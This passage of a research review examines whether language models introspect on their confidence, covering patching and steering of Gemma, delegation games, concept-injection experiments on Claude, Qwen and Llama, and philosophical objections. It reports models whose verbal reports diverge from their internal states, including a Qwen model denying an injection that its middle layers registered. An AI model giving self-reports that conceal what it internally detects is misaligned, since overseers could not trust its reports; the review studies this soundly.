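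| Swapping | Moves ratings towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | Does the same at later layers | No effect |

In Gemma, which has 62 layers, the effects appear at the line break several layers before they appear at the final colon, as one would expect if the estimate travels from one to the other. The near-complete recovery at the colon is unsurprising, because the model computes the rating directly from the hidden state there. Changing the hidden state one token after the line break has no effect, which is more informative because probes can read confidence from that token too.

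### How the estimate reaches the rating

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, which stopped one token from taking in information from another. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and the answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. This is the most direct evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis.

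With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the final colon made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the instructions in between. Stopping every later token from reading the line break changed only about 20% of the ratings. In a separate test, stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, but only 40% changed when the line break alone could still read it. Much of the information that determines a rating can therefore pass through the line break, but a good deal normally reaches the rating by other routes.

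The partial recovery from patching raises the same problem. Complete recovery was unlikely because the researchers repaired one position at one layer and left the rest of the text corrupted. The missing three-quarters could come from copies of the same estimate elsewhere, such as at the last token of the answer, or from a different process. The instruction tokens come after the request for a rating and can attend to the answer, so the model may evaluate the answer afresh at some of those positions. Cutting off only the final colon does not rule out just-in-time computation spread over many tokens in this way. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but not the only one. They have strong evidence that a stored estimate affects the rating, but weaker evidence that it is the main influence.

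The main pattern also appeared in Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions. Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the line break, but noising had no effect there. Probes also found information about confidence in the reasoning text, so that information could probably reach the final colon without passing through the line break.

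### More than the probability of the answer

The stored estimate could still be simple, such as a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. That would be a first-order account, like feed-forward models of human confidence. Second-order accounts, like hierarchical models, add a partly separate process that evaluates the choice.

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the minimum and the value for the first token. They then measured how much of the variation in stated confidence these could predict, with and without the hidden state at the line break:

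variance added by the hidden state = R²(summaries and hidden state) − R²(summaries alone) = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

The token probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in the ratings (R²), and the hidden state at layer 40 accounted for a further 38%. Steering also had no effect at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word. So the rating mostly expresses something other than the probability of the answer.

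This does not show what the additional 38% reflects. It could be a judgement of whether the answer fits the question, or a sense that the answer is a well-known name. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) partly address this in a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma its own answers, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. The table shows how well different measures predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject.

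| Predictor | AUROC among wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the line break | 0.96 |

A first-order system by definition chooses the answer it finds most probable, but it could still detect some of its own errors. An answer can be the most probable of many and still have only a 20% chance of being right, and a system with access to that figure could reply that it was probably wrong. Kumaran and colleagues' argument that such a system could not detect its errors at all is therefore too strong. The table gives better evidence for an internal evaluation. Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which errors the model would catch, while stated confidence, collected beforehand, did fairly well.

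Patching worked better here than it had for ratings. When the answer was corrupted, restoring the activations at the line break at layer 30 brought back about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Noising the line break alone had no effect, so the model doesn't need it to detect errors. Noising it together with the last answer token did more damage in the middle layers than noising the answer token alone, which suggests that the two carry overlapping information.

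The researchers also gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written. It detected these more easily than its own errors, and most easily when they had nothing to do with the question. A rule based on how famous the answer was could not easily produce this pattern, since an irrelevant answer can be as famous as the right one. The result therefore suggests that Gemma judges how well the answer fits the question.

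A process that works on anyone's answer is judging a piece of text and need not represent how the model produced that text. This limits what one can conclude about introspection. Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to recognition in human memory, in which a person who cannot recall a name can still tell that a suggested one is wrong. They use "second-order" to mean that the evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model performs second-order monitoring, which would need further evidence.

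One finding comes closer to showing self-knowledge. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right, but the probe at the line break did so weakly (AUROC 0.61). The probe did better on answers Gemma had not written (0.81 to 0.86). The hidden state may therefore contain some information about whether the model can find a better answer that is missing from its stated confidence.

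### Acting on confidence without reporting it

If the model has an internal estimate, it should be able to use that estimate for more than ratings. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed on 57% of questions when it had the option. Its confidence in the earlier round without that option, measured from token probabilities, predicted which questions it would pass on. A drop of 0.1 in confidence raised the chance of passing by about 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant material.

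Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models tested, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the idea that stated confidence reflects something that also guides behaviour and that token probabilities don't capture.

Gemma passed on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because the steering direction reflects the margin between answering and passing and so may encode willingness to answer as well as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the effect of steering came from a shift in confidence and a quarter from a change in the decision rule. But they measured the shift in confidence partly by the probability of passing, which is very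 close to the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Christopher Ackerman set out to avoid self-reports in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees a series of questions and how often a teammate got them right. It must then answer each new question or hand it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing their combined number of correct answers. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should hand those over.

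Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand, so he could compare its decisions with its earlier results. He calculated the partial correlation between answering a question correctly beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game, which measures how closely the two go together once the influence of other factors is removed. Those factors were topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, where possible, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation.

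Whether a model was right is a poor stand-in for how sure it was, since a confident model can be wrong. For some models Ackerman could use the spread of probability over the four options instead:

entropy = −(sum over the options of p × log p)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached almost 0.5 in the best model. Most models for which these probabilities were available showed a significant effect on both sets of multiple-choice questions, and newer models tended to do better.

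These effects are modest. Ackerman reports that the surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's earlier results did. Models also misused the cues. For example, several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. In nearly 30% of cases where a cue significantly predicted delegation, the relationship ran in the wrong direction. Ackerman cannot be certain that he controlled for every cue, and he notes that training may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, gives a top score of 0.32 without controls, and describes this as roughly a maximum because a model could achieve part of it by using question length.

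Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's choices raised the team's accuracy above both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some of the failures may have little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, and when models did answer, almost 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so an estimate that was right for the first answer may not fit the second.

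A second game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was, and has to choose a different one. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the response had been lost, but even the best achieved about half the possible increase. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase on both question sets that random choice, deliberately implausible choice or added noise could not explain. These results are evidence about self-prediction, and Ackerman points out that a model could judge well whether it knows an answer without being able to anticipate which answer it will give.

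### Injected concepts and prefilled answers

Introspective reports of confidence are hard to test because nobody has an independent way to know the model's internal estimate. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model. He found a direction for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded Claude's hidden states just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words.

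He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, that he would do so on half of the trials, and that it should say whether it detected one and what it was about. During the trial he added one of the directions to the hidden states. He counted a response as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before or while naming the word. Otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own output, for example after writing about bread.

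Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials. With that sample size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

Lindsey found that injections did not make a model say yes more often to 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This is evidence against the explanation that injections just make a model more likely to say yes. The success rate was still 18% in a version where the model could say no and then talk about any concept. This also counts against the explanation that an injection makes the model more likely to talk about a concept, such as bread, and that it claims to detect a thought only as a way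 to bring the concept up.

The model's ability to detect injected concepts depended heavily on the set-up. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept as an internal state. Injecting random directions worked less well than injecting meaningful ones, even at much greater strength. This is some evidence against a mechanism that responds only to the size of a disturbance, although Lindsey thinks a more selective anomaly detector could explain the results. Other researchers have disputed whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection.

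Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary use. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. When he injected the "bread" direction while the model read the sentence, before the reply, it more often claimed to have meant "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the same direction after the reply did not have this effect. The model seems to check the word against what its earlier hidden states prepared it to say, rather than only rereading the conversation.

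Such a check resembles error detection, but it detects whether a word was intended, and a model can intend a wrong answer. The injection experiments therefore support the general claim that some self-reports depend on internal states, but they do not show that confidence reports do. Lindsey also mentions an earlier study of a Claude model that makes it harder to extend the claim to confidence reports. In that study, the mechanism that registered whether the model knew of a person or thing seemed to be separate from the one that retrieved facts about it. A model could thus judge correctly that it knows something without inspecting the process that would produce the answer.

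Lindsey calls the abilities he found highly unreliable and says that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He adds that even when a model really does detect an injected thought, much of what it says about the thought, such as that it feels intense, may be made up.

### Reports that share a cause with behaviour

If reports draw on the same internal state as behaviour, the overlap should be visible. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for it using preferences that the researchers trained into a model. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The training data contained only choices. The researchers then asked the model to state the weights and compared its report with the weights its choices implied.

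| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. In between, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers, perhaps because the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could access them there.

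The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. They measured the overlap on a scale where 1 means the two tasks use the parts in the same proportions and 0 means the proportions are unrelated. The average overlap was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced more of the model's behaviour on the other.

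This is the clearest demonstration that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes, and that training on the behaviour alone can produce such a report. However, it concerns preferences, and the hidden weights are fixed in the trained model, while confidence changes with every question. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score is not good evidence that a particular model's reports are ungrounded.

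### No test of progress reports

These experiments all concern finished answers, answers the model might give, single concepts or settled preferences. None tests a model's reports of whether its current work is getting closer to the goal.

For reports of progress, the closest evidence comes from Magistral Small. A probe predicted the model's eventual confidence rating better from later points in its reasoning than from earlier ones, and best from the last token before the answer. But the model gave that rating only after answering, and it was judging whether the answer was correct rather than how well the reasoning was going. The probe's predictions might improve because the model gradually settles on an answer, which it could also do when that answer is wrong.

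A more basic obstacle to extending the confidence results to progress is that the estimate at the line break depends on a complete answer that the model can compare with the question. Halfway through a proof or a programming task, there may be no such answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models reuse the same signal at intermediate points, where it prompts them to go back and try something else. They have not tested this, and a signal that a candidate answer is wrong would still not indicate how far the model is from the right one.

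## The view that reports are inferences any reader could make

A language model could base its confidence reports on the visible question and answer, along with what training taught it about which questions people and models tend to miss. A quiz show viewer can often predict a contestant's mistakes in a similar way, because the capital of France is easy and the middle name of a minor nineteenth-century composer is hard, whoever is answering. If the model works this way, its reports may still be accurate, but another reader of the same text could have made them too.

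### The observers of 1977

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own behaviour in much this way. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

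In several experiments like this, the experimenters also asked people who had not been in the situation to predict how it would affect them or others. This control gets less attention than the participants' errors, but it suggests where their answers came from. In one study, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about the mess in a baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

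Word associations gave a similar result. Observers' guesses about which cue words would prompt which responses correlated with what participants said about themselves, while both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were using the same everyday theories about what causes what. They quote the psychologist Daryl Bem, who held that if people's reports match those of observers, there is no need to assume that people draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge". On this account, people's explanations can still be right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

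The evidence is stronger because both groups made the same mistakes. Two groups can be equally accurate for different reasons, but they are unlikely to share peculiar errors unless they reason alike. Nisbett and Wilson admit that participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the questions came seconds or minutes after the event, so the studies don't show that people could never observe their own thinking. The studies also concern the causes of a choice, and someone who is wrong about why they chose an answer may still be a good judge of whether it is right.

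### How well equipped the outsider should be

The equivalent test for a model compares its report about itself with another system's guess. If the guess is just as good, the report gives no evidence of privileged access. The result depends on what the outsider has to work with. Singh and colleagues express the requirement in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let t be the text, h(t) the hidden states it produces, and y(t) a label that describes those states. Privileged access then requires:

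I(t; y(t)) is low, and I(h(t); y(t)) is high

Taken literally, no undisturbed model could meet this condition. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it on the same text and recover them. The text therefore carries at least as much information about the label as the hidden states do:

I(t; y(t)) ≥ I(h(t); y(t))

The condition makes sense only if it refers to what an outsider can extract with limited effort. Singh and colleagues apply it this way in practice, using simple classifiers as outsiders. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues say that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider's greater accuracy would count against introspection if it came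 from a single quick reading, but not if it required sampling a hundred answers from a copy of the model. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own sampling temperature appeared to meet a looser definition of introspection but did not meet this one.

### Models compared with their near-twins

A second language model can be a much better-informed outsider than a person. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were almost the same model, such as several versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

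The first experiment was about grammar. Take the sentences "The keys are on the table" (S1) and "The keys is on the table" (S2). The researchers measured a model's preference between such sentences directly, from the probability it assigns to each, and also by asking it which was the better English sentence, with "1" or "2" as the possible replies:

direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

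They asked in both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of replying "1" would cancel out. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match its near-twin's.

Most models did well by both methods, but the methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's stated preferences also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models, other models in the same family, or the same model before or after instruction training. Only models outside these groups differed significantly from it. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

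These results are less decisive than they look, because one of the analyses could miss real introspection. It tests whether a model's stated preferences match its own direct preferences more closely than the correlation between two models' direct preferences would predict. Suppose model A's stated preferences matched its direct preferences perfectly, and its direct preferences correlated at 0.9 with model B's. A's stated preferences would then correlate at 1 with its own direct preferences and at 0.9 with B's. Each figure equals the correlation between A's direct preferences and those of the model being predicted, so the analysis would show no special effect of a model predicting itself, even though A had reported its own preferences perfectly.

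The comparison between groups of models avoids this flaw but has trouble detecting a weak effect. If A's stated preferences were a noisy copy of its direct ones, correlated with them at only 0.4, the expected correlation with B would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is hard to distinguish from 0.4. The experiments do rule out that models reliably read off their own probabilities when asked about language, since the two methods would then have agreed far better.

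Song and colleagues discuss some evidence against this view from an earlier study. In it, models fine-tuned to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the advantage could come from other differences between the models, and that it appeared strongly only after special training. Neither study asked models how likely their answers were to be right, so the results apply to confidence only by analogy.

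### Reading confidence from the reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics and asked it for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They varied how much the model reasoned before answering. If it stopped too soon, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how widely the answers were spread. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

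| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | Spread of ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Facts | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

With much longer reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence reached 0.88 across all the questions. On mathematics this is unsurprising, because reasoning helps the model find the answer. But on factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma think reasoning helps because it brings up alternative answers. A model asked where Charles Babbage was born might write that it was probably Cambridge, then consider London, then return to Cambridge. Its final confidence figure would summarise how much it had wavered in the text.

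Anyone who reads the reasoning should then be able to produce the same figure. Podolak and Verma gave a separate model only DeepSeek's chain of thought and had it assign probabilities to possible final answers. If it gave Cambridge 90% and London 10%, for instance, its uncertainty came to:

entropy = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The reader reconstructed confidences very similar to DeepSeek's and was about as good as DeepSeek at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence that a confidence report can be an inference from visible text.

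Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of confidence that it could report, but their evidence does not establish this. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is modest but above chance, and a model could have a good internal estimate but report it poorly. The experiments on Gemma described earlier found such a stored estimate.

The chain of thought may also contain confidence reports. When a model writes "probably Cambridge", something has to make "probably" more likely than "certainly". If that is an internal estimate, the reader is recovering it from the model's hedges. The experiment shows that the final number adds little information beyond the reasoning, but it doesn't show what produces the hedges.

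### What training can teach a model about its own errors

A model can also learn facts about itself in training, for example that it tends to get chemistry questions wrong. It could then give useful confidence reports without introspecting, and anyone who had seen its results could do the same. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (2026) by training ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right.

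Early in training, the models' confidence came to track how consistently they would choose the same answer, whether or not it was right, and this carried over to other sets of questions. Confidence came to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data. Yax and colleagues infer that such training may not teach a model to notice errors it makes confidently.

The local part fits the outsider view well. A model that has learned where its mistakes lie within one set of questions has something like a teacher's knowledge of a pupil. But consistency is a property of the individual model and isn't visible in the question. An outsider could measure it by asking the model the same question many times, which takes more work than a single prediction. The trained models may therefore have a small advantage over outsiders, because they need less work to make the same judgment.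 They would resemble people who judge whether they know an answer by how easily it comes to mind, inferring correctness from a private cue.

### Labels made from hidden states

Some experiments that seem to demonstrate access to hidden states can be solved from the text. In biofeedback, a design by Ji-An and colleagues, the researcher runs sentences through a model, measures its hidden states along a chosen direction, and labels each sentence according to the measurement. The model then sees a list of labeled sentences and has to label a new one. Success looks like self-monitoring because the labels come from measurements of the model's own hidden states.

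The model could also be doing ordinary classification. If the chosen direction separates cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, the model only has to detect that the sentences labelled "1" are cheerful. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the input, using the numbers a model assigns to each word before any layer processes it in context. These classifiers did as well as the models.

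Singh and colleagues also examined a version in which the label records whether a model sticks to what it learned in training or defers to a false statement in the prompt. Features of the people and things named in the question largely predict this label, even though it sounds like a fact about the model's inner state. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer revealed them, the models' performance fell towards chance.

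These results support the outsider view more directly than equal performance alone would, because the models did no better than a reader of the text and got worse when the clues available to such a reader disappeared. The labels concern beliefs and other properties rather than confidence. Still, anyone who claims that a model reports an internal signal of correctness should check how well a classifier can predict the same reports from the question and answer alone.

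### Telling tampering from odd input

Injecting a concept is a better test, because the prompt is the same with or without the injection, and an outsider who has only the prompt cannot tell the two cases apart better than chance. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude sometimes noticed an injected concept, which seems to refute the claim that models have only the prompt to base their reports on.

Singh and colleagues suggest instead that the model may detect that something is odd without distinguishing a disturbance of its hidden states from a strange prompt. They added a third kind of trial to the usual two, with an odd input but no tampering. A model that monitors its internal states should report tampering only when someone has altered them, whereas a model that only detects oddness would also report it when the input is odd. Three open models could not reliably tell tampering from odd inputs.

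Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and examined what the models reported about the injections they detected. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported detecting an injection in up to 54% of its intelligible replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither reported one in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%.

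When the models guessed wrong, they often guessed the same word. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they leaned towards common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

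In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald wrote the injected concept into the conversation as if the model had said it. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 18 percentage points but its detection rate by no more than 11, so identification and detection seem to depend partly on different processes. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with a real signal that something happened and a made-up story about what it was.

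Some of the apparent detection may also come from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at some layers. If they are right, the outsider view is wrong about detection, because the model could not have learned of the injection from the text. The view may still be right about the description that follows.

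### Smaller models at chance

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reports that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters almost completely failed to detect changes to their computation. He altered part of a model's computation while it worked on a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. He paired each altered run with an unaltered one, called a sham, so a model that always said yes would score no better than chance. Across 11,216 pairs, the AUROC for telling real changes from shams was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

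The hidden states of two models contained the information needed for a correct report. Probes on those states could tell altered from unaltered runs with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams right, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training. Ferrara locates the failure between the internal state and the words. On the outsider view, we would expect this failure when the text gives no clue.

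Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it was less confident in that answer when he had altered its computation. Its confidence separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. So a change in the hidden states can affect a confidence report even when the verbal answer stays the same. The model need not have detected the change, since disturbing a computation could make all of its outputs less decisive, including the confidence rating.

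A model may also be able to detect something that it fails to report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied in its answers that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. The logit lens, a technique that reads a model's middle layers as if they were the last one, revealed signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

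Kulveit also found information about which of nine concepts had been injected, 0.61 bits without the explanation and 1.05 bits with it. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Some of this information could come from the steering itself, because injecting "bread" makes words about bread more likely whether or not the model recognises it as an injection. This weakens the apparent evidence against a detector that is blind to content. The improvement in detection is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that tests based on a model's default answers underestimate what it can detect.

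In *LLM Introspection*, a review published in December, Shiller (2026) repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested how far explanations without introspection could account for the results. He calls the picture "fairly messy". He judges that other factors can explain much of what looked like metacognitive access, which undermines the case for it but does not settle the matter. His conclusion depends partly on his assumption that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, which leads him to require strong evidence that a model introspects. Someone who expected training to produce useful self-monitoring would read the same mixed results more favourably.

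### Out-of-date beliefs about ability

A model asked about its general ability has no finished answer to inspect. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent frontier models about themselves without the system prompt that normally identifies them. The models recognised their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their size relative to the rest of the family. They also underestimated their ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability.

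Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write code to test themselves. The models hardly changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released later. He suggests that their beliefs about themselves come largely from text about earlier models rather than from their own behaviour, although training had put them through millions of attempts at very difficult tasks.

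Variengien describes these as quick experiments, and the explanation is a hypothesis. They do show models reasoning about themselves like poorly informed outsiders, since a person who looked up recent benchmark results would have done better. But a model that underestimates its general ability may still judge particular answers well, just as a student who wrongly thinks she is bad at history may still know which of her answers were guesses. If the underestimate carried over to single answers, it could lower all of the model's confidence ratings, hurting calibration but leaving discrimination unchanged.

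### What a match with an outsider proves

Early critics of Nisbett and Wilson objected to their use of observers. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between participants' and observers' explanations is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thinking. Someone who did observe why they acted would also agree with observers whenever the reason was obvious. Participants and observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies made the same errors, which partly answers this objection, because accurate self-observation should have prevented the participants' errors. But both groups may also have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

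The same objection applies to models. A model could report its confidence or progress accurately by inference alone, just as someone who knows that it is January can guess that it is about 5 degrees outside without reading a thermometer. The test for DeepSeek, as for Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants, is whether adding its own judgement to an outsider's improves the prediction.

Interventions test more directly how a model produces its reports. The swaps of hidden states in Gemma showed that its confidence ratings do not come only from rereading the text. However, the stored state could contain a judgement that any competent reader would make, such as that "Canberra" is a sensible answer to a question about Australia. A report can therefore have an internal cause without privileged access, and to that extent the two views are compatible. They disagree about whether the internal state holds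 information that a reader with similar knowledge would lack. Having a near-twin model rate the same answers, as in the experiments on grammar, would test this for confidence.

Another reply is that the experiments have tested the wrong models. Nearly all of the negative results come from open models, many of them small by current standards, because these experiments need access to hidden states or token probabilities. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best, although the pattern across models was complex and depended on how Anthropic had trained them after the initial stage. Singh and colleagues could not repeat his experiment on the same model because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its hidden states. Shiller accepts that independent researchers lack access to the most plausible candidates for introspection. He argues that,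 since other explanations account for similar behaviour in open models, researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different.

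## The view that language models have nothing to introspect

Some philosophers would deny that a language model introspects even if a company showed that the model's confidence reports were accurate and came from an internal state that no outsider could see. They hold that introspection is a subject's knowledge of its own mind, and that a language model either has no subject or has no special way of knowing about itself.

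In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that language models have nothing to introspect. She raises three challenges to what she calls the lightweight account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She grants the models a little more in each challenge than in the one before, and thinks any one of the three is enough.

### No persistent subject

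Zakharova argues that a model that writes "I feel uncertain" may be playing a character, the helpful assistant. Similarly, a novelist can write a convincing diary for a fictional character, but the character has not introspected, because there is no such person.

Zakharova doubts that a language model has anything like the author behind a diary. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she points out that each step of a conversation is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only the record of the conversation links them. Even Derek Parfit, who thought the self might be an illusion, held that a person lasts through time only if the right causal links, such as memories and persisting beliefs, connect earlier mental states to later ones. In her view, a transcript that the model reads at each step is not such a link.

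Comșa and Shanahan raise a similar worry about their own experiments. Any model could take over another model's conversation and continue it as if it had written the earlier turns, so its report about an earlier turn may describe a different system. They therefore asked the model to write a text and report on it in a single reply, which they treat as the work of one entity.

Within a reply, hidden states link one step to the next, as does the transcript. When Gemma rated its confidence, hidden states from the end of the answer affected the number through attention. An earlier internal state therefore helped cause a later report, even if the link lasted only seconds. This makes the objection weak against "I am 80% sure" when the model has just given the answer. The objection is stronger against a report late in a long agent task, where "I have already tested this" may refer to work that another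 model did and that this one has access to only through the log.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if "I" refers to the model and the reported state helped cause the statement. To find out where such statements come from, Šekrst tested Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small open models with public versions from different stages of training. A fully trained OLMo 2 model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary, but produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI.

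Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large body of text the models were first trained on, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the statements were about consciousness, not confidence. The right sort of cause for a confidence rating, which Gemma's had, doesn't alone show that the rating's "I" refers to the model rather than the assistant character.

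### Whose state is it?

Some reports about yourself can be wrong about what state you are in, but not about whose state it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. For example, you might mistake nerves for hunger, but you can't feel hungry in the usual way and then wonder who is hungry. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker imagined someone asking the question that never comes up, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Reports based on a photograph don't have this immunity. If you see a sunburnt back in a photograph of a crowded beach, take it for your own and say "I got burnt that day", you could be right that somebody got burnt and wrong that it was you.

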